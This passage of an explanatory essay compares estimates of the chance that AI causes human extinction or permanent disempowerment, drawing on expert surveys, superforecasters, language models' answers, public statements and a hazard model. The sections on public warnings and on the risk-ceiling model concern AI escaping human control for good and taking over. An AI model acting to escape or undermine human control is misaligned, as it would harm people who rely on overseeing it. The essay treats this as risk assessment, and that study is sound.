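The 100-year question makes a better comparison. It doesn't assume HLMI either, so the only adjustments needed are to remove disempowerment and move the deadline from 2123 to 2100. If extinction before 2100 accounts for 60% of a respondent's 5%, the adjusted figure is 3%. The median ESPAI respondent and the median AI expert in the tournament may therefore agree.

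The AI experts and the superforecasters answered the same question, so the eightfold difference between their medians shows that they disagree. Longterm Wiki reports that their beliefs barely converged, even though the tournament included structured debate. Individual forecasts varied far more than the medians. The middle 90% of experts and superforecasters, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, gave forecasts from about one in a million to 37%.

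Later events offer some evidence about which group understood AI better. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to developments in AI that then occurred, while experts in the field had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more so. However, counting only developments that occurred favors anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. A fair score would also count developments that people expected but that didn't happen. Even a good record on short-term progress wouldn't show who is right about extinction, since a person can foresee what machines will do and still misjudge whether people will keep them under control.

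### The ESPAI and the safety leaders

The summit attendees' median of 25% is five times the ESPAI's 5%. The question they answered had no condition, so it should be compared with the 100-year question, which also covers extinction or disempowerment. The two questions still differ in wording in three ways.

The summit question asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 without mentioning AI, so nuclear wars and natural pandemics counted too. One attendee wrote that most of their probability for extinction came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. Milder losses of control could also count, because the summit question only required disempowerment to be permanent, while AI Impacts asks about disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction. Both differences raise the summit figure, although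 its earlier deadline lowers it, because the 100-year question covers another 23 years.

Suppose an attendee answers 25%, with 3 points for causes other than AI and 5 points for disempowerment too mild for AI Impacts' wording. That leaves 17%, before adding anything for the years after 2100. The figure would fall to 5% only if those two categories made up four-fifths of the original answer. Some attendees may have thought that way, since one put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. But it is unlikely that most did, because AI safety was a main topic of the meeting.

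Comparing the remaining 17% with the impact question also requires dividing it by the chance that HLMI arrives before 2100. If that chance is 95%, and only HLMI can cause the disaster, the result is about 18%. The adjustment is small because most attendees expected powerful AI soon. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The organizers defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

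Most of the gap therefore comes from differences of opinion, which depend heavily on who was surveyed. The lowest answer among the 59 respondents was 5%, the same as the median ESPAI answer, and the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%. People who attend a summit on existential security usually already believe the danger is worth devoting their careers to, and a critic of the survey argued that the organizers had partly invited people with similar views. An organizer agreed that the group was selected this way but thought the reading material sent to attendees had less influence than the critic believed.

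The two surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI advanced a lot between them. ESPAI respondents might give higher figures today.

### The same question, asked of language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers, each asked the any-cause question five times at each reasoning setting. The typical answer was about 10%, which is twice the median of the 1,321 researchers who received the identically worded question but below their mean of 16.2%.

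The models' estimates can be compared with the 5% figure without adjustment, but they aren't independent of human estimates, because the models' training data includes a great deal of human writing about AI risk, possibly including the ESPAI results. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that the human estimates are right.

### Personal estimates made in public

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave the time frame as ten years. This is one person's unconditional estimate, so it differs from the ESPAI's 5% in more than size.

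The 2023 ESPAI forecast implies roughly a 30% chance of HLMI by 2037. For someone who accepts that forecast and puts the risk at 5% whenever HLMI arrives, HLMI that arrives by 2037 contributes about 1.5 percentage points of risk. Some of that risk is for disasters that happen after 2037 or fall short of extinction, so the chance that HLMI kills everyone by 2037 must be lower. The Anthropic researcher's figure is at least seven times as high.

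A 10% risk of extinction within ten years implies a risk well above 5% if HLMI arrives in that time. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within the decade and only HLMI could kill everyone, the risk given its arrival is at least 20%. If the chance of arrival is 80%, the risk is at least 12.5%.

Other estimates differ in their assumptions and deadlines. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two. Irving put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without a deadline. Williams reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is conditional, like the ESPAI's 5%, but its condition concerns how people respond to AI rather than what machines can do.

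Removing the condition could lower Williams's 70% figure considerably. Someone who agreed with that figure, but saw a 40% chance of regulation or a slowdown and put the risk at 10% in that case, would estimate the unconditional risk at 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10%, or 46%.

Turner's estimate has no such condition. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that he gave a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years and added, "It depends on what we do next". He presumably averaged over the policies he thinks likely, just as someone answering the impact question averages over arrival dates.

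Some of the best-known warnings contain no number. Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned of a "real risk" that AI progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. One reader might take "meaningful" or "real" to mean 2%, and another 30%.

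An average of the personal estimates would not replace a survey, because people choose whether to announce a number and reporters are more likely to write about a high one. The estimates show that some people who have worked at leading AI companies see a much higher and nearer risk than the median ESPAI respondent did in 2023, but not how common that view is.

### Surveys that measure something else

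Several recent surveys that look relevant can't be converted into a probability of extinction. The 3% from the University College London survey, described by Responsible AI UK, is a share of respondents, not a probability, so it resembles the tournament's 3% only by coincidence. The survey team valued the answers as evidence of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

Surveys about policy are also hard to compare with the 5% figure. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A person could favor a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction, or because of job losses. Someone else could put the risk at 20% and still oppose a slowdown because they expect less careful developers to take the lead.

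The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most national security experts in its survey thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. This result doesn't show how large a risk they saw or would tolerate. An expert who tolerates a 0.1% risk and sees a 0.2% risk would give the same answer as one who tolerates 10% and sees 20%.

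Müller and Bostrom mention a much older survey. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", and most of the rest called it "substantial". Researchers are still divided, but these answers can't be turned into percentages.

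Some surveys collect probabilities, but for much milder disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated risks over the next five years under two scenarios, business as usual and pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. Even with those efforts, they gave several risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Comparing the two scenarios shows how much experts think precautions would help, which the ESPAI's single conditional question can't show.

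The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any source and then with AI as the direct cause. The two answers separate AI from other dangers, which the summit question mixed together. But the outcome is much broader than extinction, which AI experts in the 2022 tournament considered only a quarter as likely.

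An earlier round of the panel came closer to the impact question. Panelists forecast AI's overall impact on human society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Someone who expects HLMI in 2047 would mostly be rating weaker AI, so the result can't replace the 5% figure, which has no deadline.

According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a reader found that it had misdescribed a question. The question had asked panelists to predict what other people would conclude, not how likely they themselves thought an event was.

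### Questions that fix the date or the speed

No large survey of AI researchers appears to have asked for the risk given a particular HLMI arrival date or takeoff speed. Müller and Bostrom came close. On one page, they asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans within 2 years of HLMI and within 30, and then asked about HLMI's long-run impact. But they asked for a single set of impact probabilities, rather than separate sets for fast and slow takeoffs. They published the raw data, so anyone could check whether people who expected a fast takeoff also gave higher risks.

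In a pilot with 18 forecasters, METR specified developments in advance and asked how they would change AI progress and society, but did not ask how likely extinction would be if they occurred.

In the summit survey, attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. The correlation between the year and the risk was weak, at −0.25, so differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk answers. The 2100 deadline probably didn't cause this correlation, because everyone's 50% date for AGI fell between 2027 and 2045, leaving at least 55 years for a disaster to happen before the deadline. The result fits Anna's view that early arrival is dangerous, but general pessimism about AI could also lead people to give both early dates and high risks.

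*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast AI companies should proceed if more capable systems are more likely to escape human control for good. It uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the probability of such a catastrophe is 75% over a full-speed takeoff. The 75% is an input to the model, not a survey result.

The model describes danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of

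1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to a total hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

Part of the danger in the model is a "step hazard", which builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. If the total hazard of 1.39 were all step hazard, spreading the same progress over four years instead of one would cut the monthly hazard to a quarter but leave the total probability at 75%. A slower takeoff would reduce this danger only if people used the time to make each step safer. If extra safety research halved the hazard of every step, the total hazard would fall to 0.69 and the probability to 50%.

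The 75% is hard to reconcile with typical ESPAI answers. In 2023, the median respondent gave a fast takeoff a 20% chance. If someone with that view also put the risk in a fast takeoff at 75%, their answer to the impact question should be at least 15%. If they answered 5% instead, they could put the risk in a fast takeoff at 25% at most, and only if they saw no risk in a slow one.
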